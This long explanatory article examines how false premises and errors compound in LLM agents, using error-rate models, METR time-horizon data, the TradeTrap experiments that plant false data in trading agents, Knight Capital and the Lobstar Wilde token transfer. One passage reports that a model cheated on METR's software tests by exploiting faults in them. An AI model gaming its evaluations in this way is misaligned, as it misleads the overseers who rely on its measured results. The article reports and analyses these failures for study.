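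The score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in chains of two, and from 0.42 to 0.27 in chains of three. To see why, the researchers matched each claim in an answer with the closest claim in the next answer.

| What happened to the claim | First to second model | Second to third model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened, so that it became less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
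| False claim amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Later models corrected or weakened claims far more often than they amplified them. Amplification was more common at the first handover than later, and hallucination scores were higher when an answer had drifted from the original question. But factual accuracy in the chains of three models fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, as the models deleted or distorted some true claims along with the false ones.

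The order of the models explains part of the improvement. Judging by the averages that Jamshidi and colleagues report for each model and position, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and LLaMA always went third, so the scores could have fallen simply because LLaMA hallucinated less. In a separate comparison of all six orders, final scores were about 0.27 for chains that ended with LLaMA and about 0.33 for chains that ended with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it went first, so reading the earlier answers does seem to have helped.

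Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs in which they planted an error, but they report no separate results for them. Those results would have given a clearer test, because the researchers could have followed the same falsehood through every chain.

The topics in this study also made errors easier to correct than they would be in many agent systems. All three models had probably learned about photosynthesis in training, so each could recognise another's mistake. A second trading agent can't have learned an account's current holdings in training, so it would need access to the broker's record to catch the first agent's error.

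### What lets an agent recover

Agents often notice when something has gone wrong and fix it. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classifies successful runs on 36 tasks that agents performed by typing commands to a computer. In 39% to 44% of these runs, depending on how the agent had been trained, the agent made an error, then diagnosed and fixed it. In the rest, it avoided the problem in advance. These figures leave out failed runs, so they do not show how likely an agent is to recover from a given error.

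Other evidence is less encouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites TRAVERSE, a collection of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Some of this difference may come from how visible the error is. A misspelled command usually produces an error message straight away, but an order based on a false forecast produces an ordinary confirmation, and a later fall in the share price could have many other causes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they can't see the error they have made, and that a signal from outside can let them recover.

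The content of that signal matters. In the grid task, Pakhomov and colleagues froze runs at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong entry, and tried different versions of its history. They measured how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect squares GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got right. The models got 51% right with a note that contained no useful information, and 66% with a note that identified the error and gave the correct entry. Most of the gain was on the square that the note named. A shorter note with only the correct entry kept most of the benefit, but the results for a note that pointed out the error without giving a replacement were inconclusive. Telling an agent about an error may therefore not be enough if it can't find the correct answer.

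Starting a fresh context can help when the problem comes from earlier text. Models in the 2023 snowballing study rejected their own false claims in a new session, and Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in non-thinking models.

Cleaning the history can make an agent's results worse when it has already acted. Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the mistaken step so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct entry, while the grid still held the wrong one. The models then got 44% of the squares right, compared with 50% when they were given the original history. Most of the loss was on other squares, so it can't be explained solely by the models having no reason to return to a square that looked finished.

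Removing a mistake from the history also removes the warning not to repeat it. Pakhomov and colleagues describe an experiment by Gumaan on much smaller models, in which agents were most likely to repeat a failed step after a restart that had deleted it from their history. A new session is safer if the agent starts by reading the current state of the account or servers and keeps an accurate record of what it has already tried.

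An independent check uses a source that the original error has not affected. Telling a model to check its own answers did not fully remove self-conditioning in the running-total task. Automatic measures of a model's uncertainty have a similar problem. Chakrabarti tested one that looks for disagreement among several answers from the same model. Its warning signal was about 30% weaker for the false claims that followed an error, when the model was confidently continuing from the mistake, than for the first error.

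An independent check of the claim about company A would use the company's own announcement. A second agent that sees only the first agent's summary is not an independent check. The agent has to make such checks often enough to catch an error before it causes a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a simple mathematical model in which an agent that never repairs its errors gets through 100 steps without failing about 10% of the time. An agent with a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step does so about 60% of the time.

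## How often does a small error rate ruin a long task?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still be unlikely to finish a long task, because every extra step is another chance to fail. Its odds depend heavily on whether it catches its mistakes in time. The simplest model assumes it never does, which makes the odds easy to calculate but too pessimistic for many real tasks.

### When every step has to succeed

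Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so the result of one step doesn't change the odds on the next. The agent gets two steps right with probability p × p and three with probability p × p × p. For n steps:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. The completion rate rises to about 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

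| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with 99% accuracy per step is more likely than not to fail once the task reaches 69 steps. If its error rate were a tenth as high, it could attempt a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

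In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this formula to argue against language models in general, counting tokens instead of steps. If each token has a probability e of leaving the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. In tweets copied on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. PPC Land reports that he called such models "doomed" in his slides for a seminar at New York University.

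The usual reply is that models can correct their errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that the independence of errors was a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and permanent in systems where a program checks the output.

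Some versions of the argument state this assumption explicitly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is a poor description of an agent drafting a report, which can go back and delete a sentence, but a better one of an agent whose order a broker has already filled.

Another reply is that many steps hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain to be right. If only ten steps in a 100-step task can ruin it, and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if any step could ruin it. But the benefit shrinks if the key steps are harder than average. If each of the ten goes wrong 10% of the time, the agent succeeds only 35% of the time.

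Errors are also not independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 57% of the tasks because the errors are concentrated in fewer of them.

Dependence can also make things worse, since past errors can cause new ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹ as a rough approximation of the error rate at step t, where q is the error rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect of earlier errors. With invented values of 0.1% for q and 0.02 for c, the error rate is about 0.7% by step 100. The paper does not fit the formula to data. These extra errors don't change the success rate if one mistake already ruins the task, but they matter when an agent could have recovered from the original mistake.

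Experiments partly support the simple pⁿ model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three possible curves across 10,664 agent runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, the best fit was geometric decline, in which each extra step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, as in pⁿ. In the other eight, accuracy held up until the task reached some length and then dropped sharply. The steepness of the decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the AI model.

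*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a sharp drop on repetitive tasks. The drop typically came between 10 and 300 items, which is far less text than the models could take in. The researchers modelled it as errors that amplify one another.

If an agent repairs a steady share of its errors, the curve falls more slowly but keeps much the same shape, so a geometric curve doesn't show that agents never recover.

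### Adding a chance of recovery

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A trading agent has just accepted the false premise that company A raised its profit forecast. At each later step, one of three things happens:

- The agent catches the error, with probability c.
- It misses the error and takes an irreversible action based on it, such as buying shares. The probability of this is (1 − c)a, where a is the chance of such an action at any step where the agent has missed the error.
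- It misses the error but does nothing irreversible, with probability (1 − c)(1 − a). The agent then starts the next step in the same position.

Here c is the chance of a catch at each step, not the overall chance of one before anyone acts, as it was in the comparison of chat and agents. If H is the chance that the false premise eventually does harm, then

H = (1 − c)a + (1 − c)(1 − a)H

The first term is the chance of harm at this step. The second is the chance of reaching the next step with the error still in place, multiplied by the chance of harm from there. Solving for H gives

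H = (1 − c)a / [1 − (1 − c)(1 − a)]

With c = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the agent has, at each step, a 30% chance of catching the error and a 7% chance of missing it and doing harm. Harm therefore comes before the catch in 7 cases out of 37, or about 19%. If c falls to 0.05, that share rises to about 66%.

| Chance of an irreversible action per step, if the error is missed | Harm when c = 30% | Harm when c = 5% |
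|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 19% | 66% |
| 50% | 54% | 90% |

An agent that mostly reads and rarely acts has many chances to find its mistake, while one that places an order at every other step has few, even if it is quite good at catching errors.

In the earlier 100-step example, far more tasks escape harm if the agent can recover from false premises. If a new false premise enters at 1% of steps and always does harm, 37% of tasks finish without harm. That rises to roughly 83% if only 19% of false premises do harm, and to roughly 52% if 66% do. This calculation treats each false premise separately and assumes the run continues until the agent either catches it or acts on it.

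The model also assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that the agent can never catch half of its false premises and has a 60% chance per step of catching each of the others. The average chance of catching a new false premise is still 30% per step, but with a = 0.1 the chance of harm rises from 19% to 53%. Almost all of that risk comes from the errors the agent can't catch, because it eventually acts on every one.

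### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, not by how long the agent takes or how many steps it uses, so a horizon can't be converted directly into an error rate per step.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent hasn't failed yet. If it is constant, success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying material, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

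P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would be 80% reliable on tasks of just under four hours, 99% reliable on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9% reliable on tasks of about one minute.

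Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, compared with a prediction of about 6%. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

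Ord changed his mind in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if the hazard falls. It was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail.

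*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It would complete 67% of one-hour tasks. If its hazard were constant and the same for all tasks, it would then complete 4% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually completes 13%. The long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones, so its overall hazard seems to fall with task length even though the hazard within each task is constant.

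Real agents succeed much more reliably on some tasks than on others of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao used repeated runs to control for these differences. If the hazard is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. In the example above, both chances are 48%. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour attempt should succeed less often.

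Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. In the older data, the results for the five strongest models pointed towards a rising hazard. In the newer data, five models could be tested the same way, and the results for three of them also pointed towards a rising hazard. But a separate analysis of only the tasks that people had been timed on found this pattern in none of ten models.

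Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but a rising hazard could also mean that longer tasks are harder for agents per minute of human time. Zhao's results rest on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, including that difficulty varies in the same way at every length. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

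METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found the 80% horizon to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap was wider for two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results for Opus 4.5, and figures in METR's review of its method (2026) imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6.

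| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |

Part of this gap may come from the way METR fits its curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours.

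The estimates are also imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The tests contained only about 230 tasks, and without the public ones the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Human completion times add uncertainty because experts' estimates of them can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

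Cheating on tests can make a model's results almost meaningless. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

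*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Such results don't show how long a task agents could complete at the reliability that trading or cloud work needs. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, because it would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

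METR's tasks also differ from running a trading account or a production system. They are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes METR's own admission that very few of them penalize mistakes. An agent can often retry failed code without doing harm, but it can't take back a trade.

In OpenAI's own research work, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to company figures in the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If doubling the length of a task squared the success rate, the second figure would be about 21%. The slower decline may again come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training, but only 25% when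 writing code for the systems that run the models. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

### Why average success hides risk

A success rate counts every failure equally, but one failed run may waste a few minutes and another may empty an account. In another invented example, two trading agents each complete 1,000 runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
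|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, earning $20 each | 950 | 990 |
| Small failures, losing $100 each | 50 | 9 |
| Large failures, losing $50,000 each | 0 | 1 |
| Total result | $14,000 gain | $31,100 loss |

Agent B succeeds in 99% of runs but loses an average of $31 per run, while agent A succeeds in 95% and earns an average of $14. An operator who compared only success rates would choose the wrong agent.

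Testing may not reveal the problem either. If agent B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a large failure on each run, a trial of 100 runs will contain no large failure about 90% of the time. An operator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and those runs would have to include the conditions that cause it.

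## What happens when a trading agent acts on false information?

A trading agent can empty an account in a single failed run even if each order looks reasonable. If the agent keeps reading the wrong number of shares, each order may make sense given that number, but the position grows until the cash runs out, the broker refuses an order or somebody notices.

### The phantom position

An agent manages an account with $5,000 in cash and is instructed to hold 10 shares of a company, which trade at $100 each. The agent sees no shares in the account, so it buys 10, and the broker fills the order. In the next round, a software fault makes the account still appear to hold none, so the agent buys another 10. The fault persists, and after five rounds the account holds 50 shares and has no cash. If the price then falls by 10%, the account loses $500 instead of the $100 it would have lost on 10 shares.

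The agent applies the same correct rule to the same false number each round, and the error compounds because the extra shares stay in the account. If the fault had occurred only once, the account would have held 20 shares for one round, and the agent would then have sold the extra 10. The cash balance is a clue that something is wrong, since the agent can't have spent $5,000 on shares and still hold none.

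The reverse case is more dangerous. The agent's instructions are to hold none of the stock, and the account starts with none, but the software reports 10 shares in every round, so the agent sells 10 each time. If the broker permits short sales, the account owes 10 more shares after every round.

| After round | Agent sees none and buys: shares held | Cash | Agent sees ten and sells: shares owed | Cash |
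|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $4,000 | 10 | $6,000 |
| 3 | 30 | $2,000 | 30 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 50 | $0 | 50 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 50 | $0 | 100 | $15,000 |

The buying stops after five rounds because the cash has run out, and the account can't lose more than its $5,000. The selling has no such limit, because each sale brings in more cash. After five rounds of selling, a 10% rise in the price costs $500, and a doubling wipes out the account. After ten rounds, a 50% rise wipes it out. Someone who looked only at the cash balance might think the agent was making money.

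### The TradeTrap experiments

Yan and colleagues created both situations in TradeTrap, their December 2025 study, and tested two agent designs. The flexible agent chooses which tools to use and when, while the fixed-pipeline agent always analyzes, decides and executes in that order. Each started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies. The simulation replayed October 2025 market data and charged no trading costs.

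In each test, the researchers falsified one component and left the others alone:

- **News.** The agent read invented stories about crises and breakthroughs, while prices stayed true.
- **Instructions.** The agent's instructions had their directional cues reversed.
- **Stored trades.** The file in which the agent kept its trading history gained trades that had never happened.
- **Current holdings.** The agent read a false number of shares for selected stocks, while a separate record kept the true number.

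The table gives the return over the month.

| What the researchers falsified | Flexible agent, clean | Flexible agent, falsified | Fixed pipeline, clean | Fixed pipeline, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% | 5.26% | not given | 5.83% |
| Instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Stored trades | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

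Reversed instructions changed how often the flexible agent traded as well as what it bought. It made 391 trades instead of 47, and at one point held almost the whole account in a single stock. On a real exchange, making eight times as many trades would also have cost more.

The damage from the invented trades was harder to see. Neither agent took an extreme position, but both missed gains and made a series of small losses. An operator watching for sudden drops might not have noticed anything wrong, because the flexible agent still made money and its largest drawdown was only 3.41%.

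### Why one false holding raised the return

False information about holdings had opposite effects on the two agents because the researchers gave them opposite errors. The flexible agent always read that it held none of one stock, so it kept buying. The fixed-pipeline agent always read that it held some, so it kept selling and built up a short position, which the simulation allowed. Share prices rose that month, so the unwanted purchases made money and the short position lost money.

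The flexible agent earned its extra two percentage points by taking more risk. Its largest holding made up 44% of the account on average, compared with 26% in the clean run. At its peak, that share reached 63%, compared with 39%. Volatility rose from 13.7% to 20.1%. An operator who judged the agent only by its return would have preferred the faulty version, even though the same false reading would probably have increased its losses in a falling market.

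Yan and colleagues say the error in effect turned the flexible agent into a buy-and-hold investor in a single stock. The effect seems to have been milder, since they report a largest holding of 44%, which leaves room for many other shares.

The fixed-pipeline agent's account ended the month at $1,928.82, after a maximum drawdown of 92%. As in the example, its reported cash kept rising as it sold, and it kept selling. Its positions averaged 647% of the account's value. At that level, a 10% rise in the price of a shorted stock costs about 65% of the account. A real broker would normally demand more money or close the position well before it grew that large, so the simulation may overstate how far such an error could go.

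The researchers conclude that fixed pipelines resist bad news fairly well but are highly vulnerable to false records of their own holdings. The test of current holdings can't show whether the designs differ in this respect, because the agents received different errors. A fair comparison would give both designs the same false number, once in a rising market and once in a falling one. The stored-trades test is closer to a fair comparison, and in it the flexible agent lost 5.9 points of return while the fixed pipeline lost 1.2.

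### Invented prices and the Apple shares

In another test, Yan and colleagues gave the flexible agent false prices and matching social media posts. This test led to the episode in which the agent reasoned about nine Apple shares it had already sold. On 22 October, it saw Apple at $100 and Microsoft at $200, both down by about 60%. It spent $1,900 on nine Apple shares and five Microsoft shares. The next day, it saw the prices at about $258 and $521, sold everything and recorded $5,667.75 in cash.

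On the 24th, the agent's log listed nine Apple shares worth $2,336.22 and $3,352.95 in cash. The total was nearly right, but the account no longer held those shares, and the cash balance should have been about $2,300 higher. The log also listed a profit of $802.80 on Microsoft, although the prices in the log implied $1,602.80.

The phantom shares did no immediate harm, because the agent placed no order that day. The agent also may not have invented the holding. The researchers' summary of its input for the 24th includes the line "Portfolio reconciliation indicates partial holding retention." If the agent received a report that some shares remained, it may have been following false data, with little or no hallucination of its own. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of hallucination than the researchers suggest.

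### How much weight the results can bear

Like other tests that plant falsehoods, TradeTrap doesn't show how often such errors occur on their own. It also kept some of the falsehoods in place for many rounds, and its invented prices were extreme. Even a crude check would flag a 60% fall in Apple's price followed by a 158% rise the next day. Smaller errors might do less damage at first but last longer.

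The fixed pipeline's baselines don't match either. Its clean return is 0.91% in two of the comparisons and 0.99% in the third, and its volatility is 9.3% in one case and 5.7% in the other, although every test is supposed to have the same starting conditions. After reading fake news, it returned 5.83%, which the study calls close to the clean baseline but is about six times either clean return. Without a run in which the pipeline read genuine news, it's impossible to tell whether the fake stories improved its performance, worsened it or had no effect.

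Yan and colleagues do not name the language model they used or report repeated runs, so some of the differences may be due to luck. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found that two runs of the same model in simulated US markets ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when they differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Wang's runs covered most of a year, so the gap might be smaller over one month. But TradeTrap's flexible agent also kept more of its money in stocks than Wang's agents did, which could make the gap larger.

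The flexible agent's two-point gain with false holdings could therefore easily be chance. The drops of six or seven points with false news, instructions and stored trades are more convincing, but the tests would need repeating. Luck can't plausibly explain a 61% loss by an agent that otherwise made about 1%, especially since the study shows its short position growing.

#### Does false news matter less than a false holding?

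Wang also ran a more careful test of false news, in which GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash each traded through three periods, including the 2020 crash, with three seeds per period. In one set of runs, Wang replaced each stock's headlines with another company's. The agents' returns were 2.2 points lower on average than in matching runs with the right headlines, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Removing all headlines changed the return by only 0.3 points.

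Every model that traded actively was more likely to buy stocks with positive headlines, but those headlines had almost no relation to the next week's returns. Share prices had usually reacted before the agents could trade. Swapping one company's news for another's therefore removed little useful information. Bad news about shares the agents already held also had little effect on whether they sold. They sold 31.4% of holdings after a bad headline and 31.2% when Wang hid the headlines.

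This doesn't refute TradeTrap's result, because the two studies used different kinds of false information. Wang's misplaced headlines pushed the agents in no consistent direction, while TradeTrap's invented crises and breakthroughs formed a coordinated story. But the finding does cast doubt on TradeTrap's baseline. Its flexible agent returned 7.81% without news and 11.59% with genuine news, so fake news looks more harmful when compared with the higher figure.

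Tests on past data can also exaggerate the value of genuine news. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company announcements and sold short after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched headlines to closing prices by date, which let the rule trade on news published after the market had closed. When each headline appeared only at its real publication time, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

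An error in the number of shares an agent thinks it holds affects its trades more directly than a false headline does. A headline is one of many things the agent weighs, and the price may already reflect it. The share count determines the size of the next order, and nothing else in the agent's decision is likely to offset a wrong count.

### False beliefs that nobody planted

Agents can also trade badly without any false belief. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents saw true prices throughout, but they sold near the bottom and bought back late. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

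Finding a false belief requires comparing what the agent wrote with what its account held. *CLQT* (2026), a test of agents that manage portfolios, lists several mismatches that appeared without any planted data. One agent's written reasons named Broadcom, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the mining company Newmont, but its account held Procter & Gamble, American Tower, NextEra Energy and Amazon. In another case, the stock with the worst signals received 12% of the money and the one with the best received 0.2%. The error may have been in the written reasons or in the trades, so these examples don't show how much money such errors cost.

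Records can also go wrong when the model makes no mistake. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that began running in August 2026 on a practice account at live market prices. Ordinary code, not a language model, checks its trading rules and sends the orders. Some rules can be used only once until a person resets them. The broker's system once returned a reply that indicated success but contained no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and marked five rules as used, although the trades had never existed. If one of those rules had been a stop-loss, which sells a stock when it falls to a set price, it would not have worked when the price fell again.

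None of AllPath's automatic checks caught the problem, and the operator found it by reading the system's journal. The false record came from the code around the language model. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded users' real cryptocurrency for up to 21 days. Its main claim is that reliability depends on the whole system between the user's wishes and the trade.

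AllPath's language model also found a mistake in its own trading rules. One strategy was supposed to stop buying a stock once it reached 12% of the account. The rule compared the holding with the number 12, but the strategy's target was written as a decimal, so 20% of the account appeared as 0.2. A holding could never reach 12 on that scale, so the limit had no effect. The model found the error in a nightly review and proposed a correction, which the operator approved. It could find this error because the evidence was in the text it was reviewing, whereas a false report of success would not have shown that five trades were missing.

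### Knight Capital, 2012

The most expensive real example of the phantom position occurred at Knight Capital, a large American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because part of its software, which involved no language model, kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out how this happened.

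Knight's order router split a customer's order, such as a purchase of 1,000 shares, into smaller orders and sent them to different exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

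In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on the router's eight servers but missed one. The new software reused a signal that had previously switched on Power Peg. When trading began on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. It sent one small order after another, with no counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router.

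The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost about 7% of the combined value of these positions, or roughly $10 million for every minute of trading. The trades also moved the prices that other investors paid and received.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the words "Power Peg disabled". These messages weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, so the orders continued after the account exceeded the limit.

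Knight's staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers too. They apparently suspected the new software, a reasonable guess given the timing, but they changed a live system before confirming the cause.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a weekend test of its emergency systems. When the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks was still using the test data and generated real price quotes from it. In agent terms, the software acted on a false premise from outside. According to the SEC, Knight fixed the fault but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other causes. Knight later settled the SEC's charges over the August 2012 losses for $12 million, without admitting or denying the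 findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

Knight's failure closely resembles the worked example because the router treated each order as unfilled, however many shares it had already traded. The failure shows how much damage this pattern can do in a real market, but not whether language models make it more or less likely. A language model might detect that its orders keep going through, but this isn't guaranteed, since TradeTrap's flexible agent kept buying after each completed purchase.

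The speed was also very different. An agent that trades once a day would need five days to reach the 50 shares in the example. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, warns that losses can occur before anyone checks a hallucinated claim, and that fact-checking takes seconds while some trades take milliseconds. That makes checking hard for high-speed trading programs, but it matters less for most agents built on language models, which usually need seconds to decide. Wang's agents decided only once every five trading days, which would leave plenty of time to ask a broker how many shares an account holds.

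### Lobstar Wilde, 2026

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens valued at about $450,000 while attempting to send about $300 worth. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* identifies its developer as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. He had built it with OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, and given it an X account and a wallet containing $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL. According to HODL FM (2026), he announced that he had told it to "make no mistakes".

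Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a cryptocurrency named after the agent, and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. When people on X asked it for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and send it to them with a mocking comment. On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR, more than 52 million tokens.

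#### The developer's explanation

Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer said that the cause was neither an exploit nor a hidden instruction from an attacker. He traced it to a crash earlier that day:

1. The agent generated a request with a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. That request became part of the session's history, so the provider rejected every later call.
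2. OpenClaw normally tells an agent to save important information before it shortens a long history. This step never ran, because the session had crashed before reaching it.
3. The developer started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It learned from them that it bought tokens and sent them to people, but not that its wallet already held 52 million.
4. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance afterwards. It took the full 52 million to be what it had just bought, and sent all of it.

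The wallet's balance was accurate, but the agent wrongly concluded that it had bought all 52 million tokens. This fits the broad definition of a hallucination, because nothing the agent had observed supported that conclusion. The missing record made the mistake easier, but the agent didn't have to guess. It could have checked the balance before the purchase and subtracted it from the balance afterwards. A price check would also have helped, since the tokens were worth about 1,500 times what the agent had just spent.

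Errors compounded less here than in the phantom position case. The crash led to a lost record, which led the agent to a false conclusion. But the agent then gave away the tokens in a single transfer, so it had no second round in which to notice the mistake.

#### Other explanations

The developer's account explains why the agent sent its entire balance of 52,439,283 tokens. ChainCatcher reports another theory from X, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point, but a thousandfold error would have matched the balance only by coincidence.

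The developer says the agent understood what it was supposed to do but was wrong about how many tokens it had bought. In August 2026, Finder, a personal finance company, instead presented the transfer as an example of an agent misreading a plain-language instruction.

His explanation is the best available, because he had access to the agent's logs and describes a specific sequence of faults. But it still depends heavily on his word, since public transaction records can show that the tokens moved but not why the agent moved them. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, according to SolanaFloor, and the attention did benefit the project.

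#### What the mistake cost

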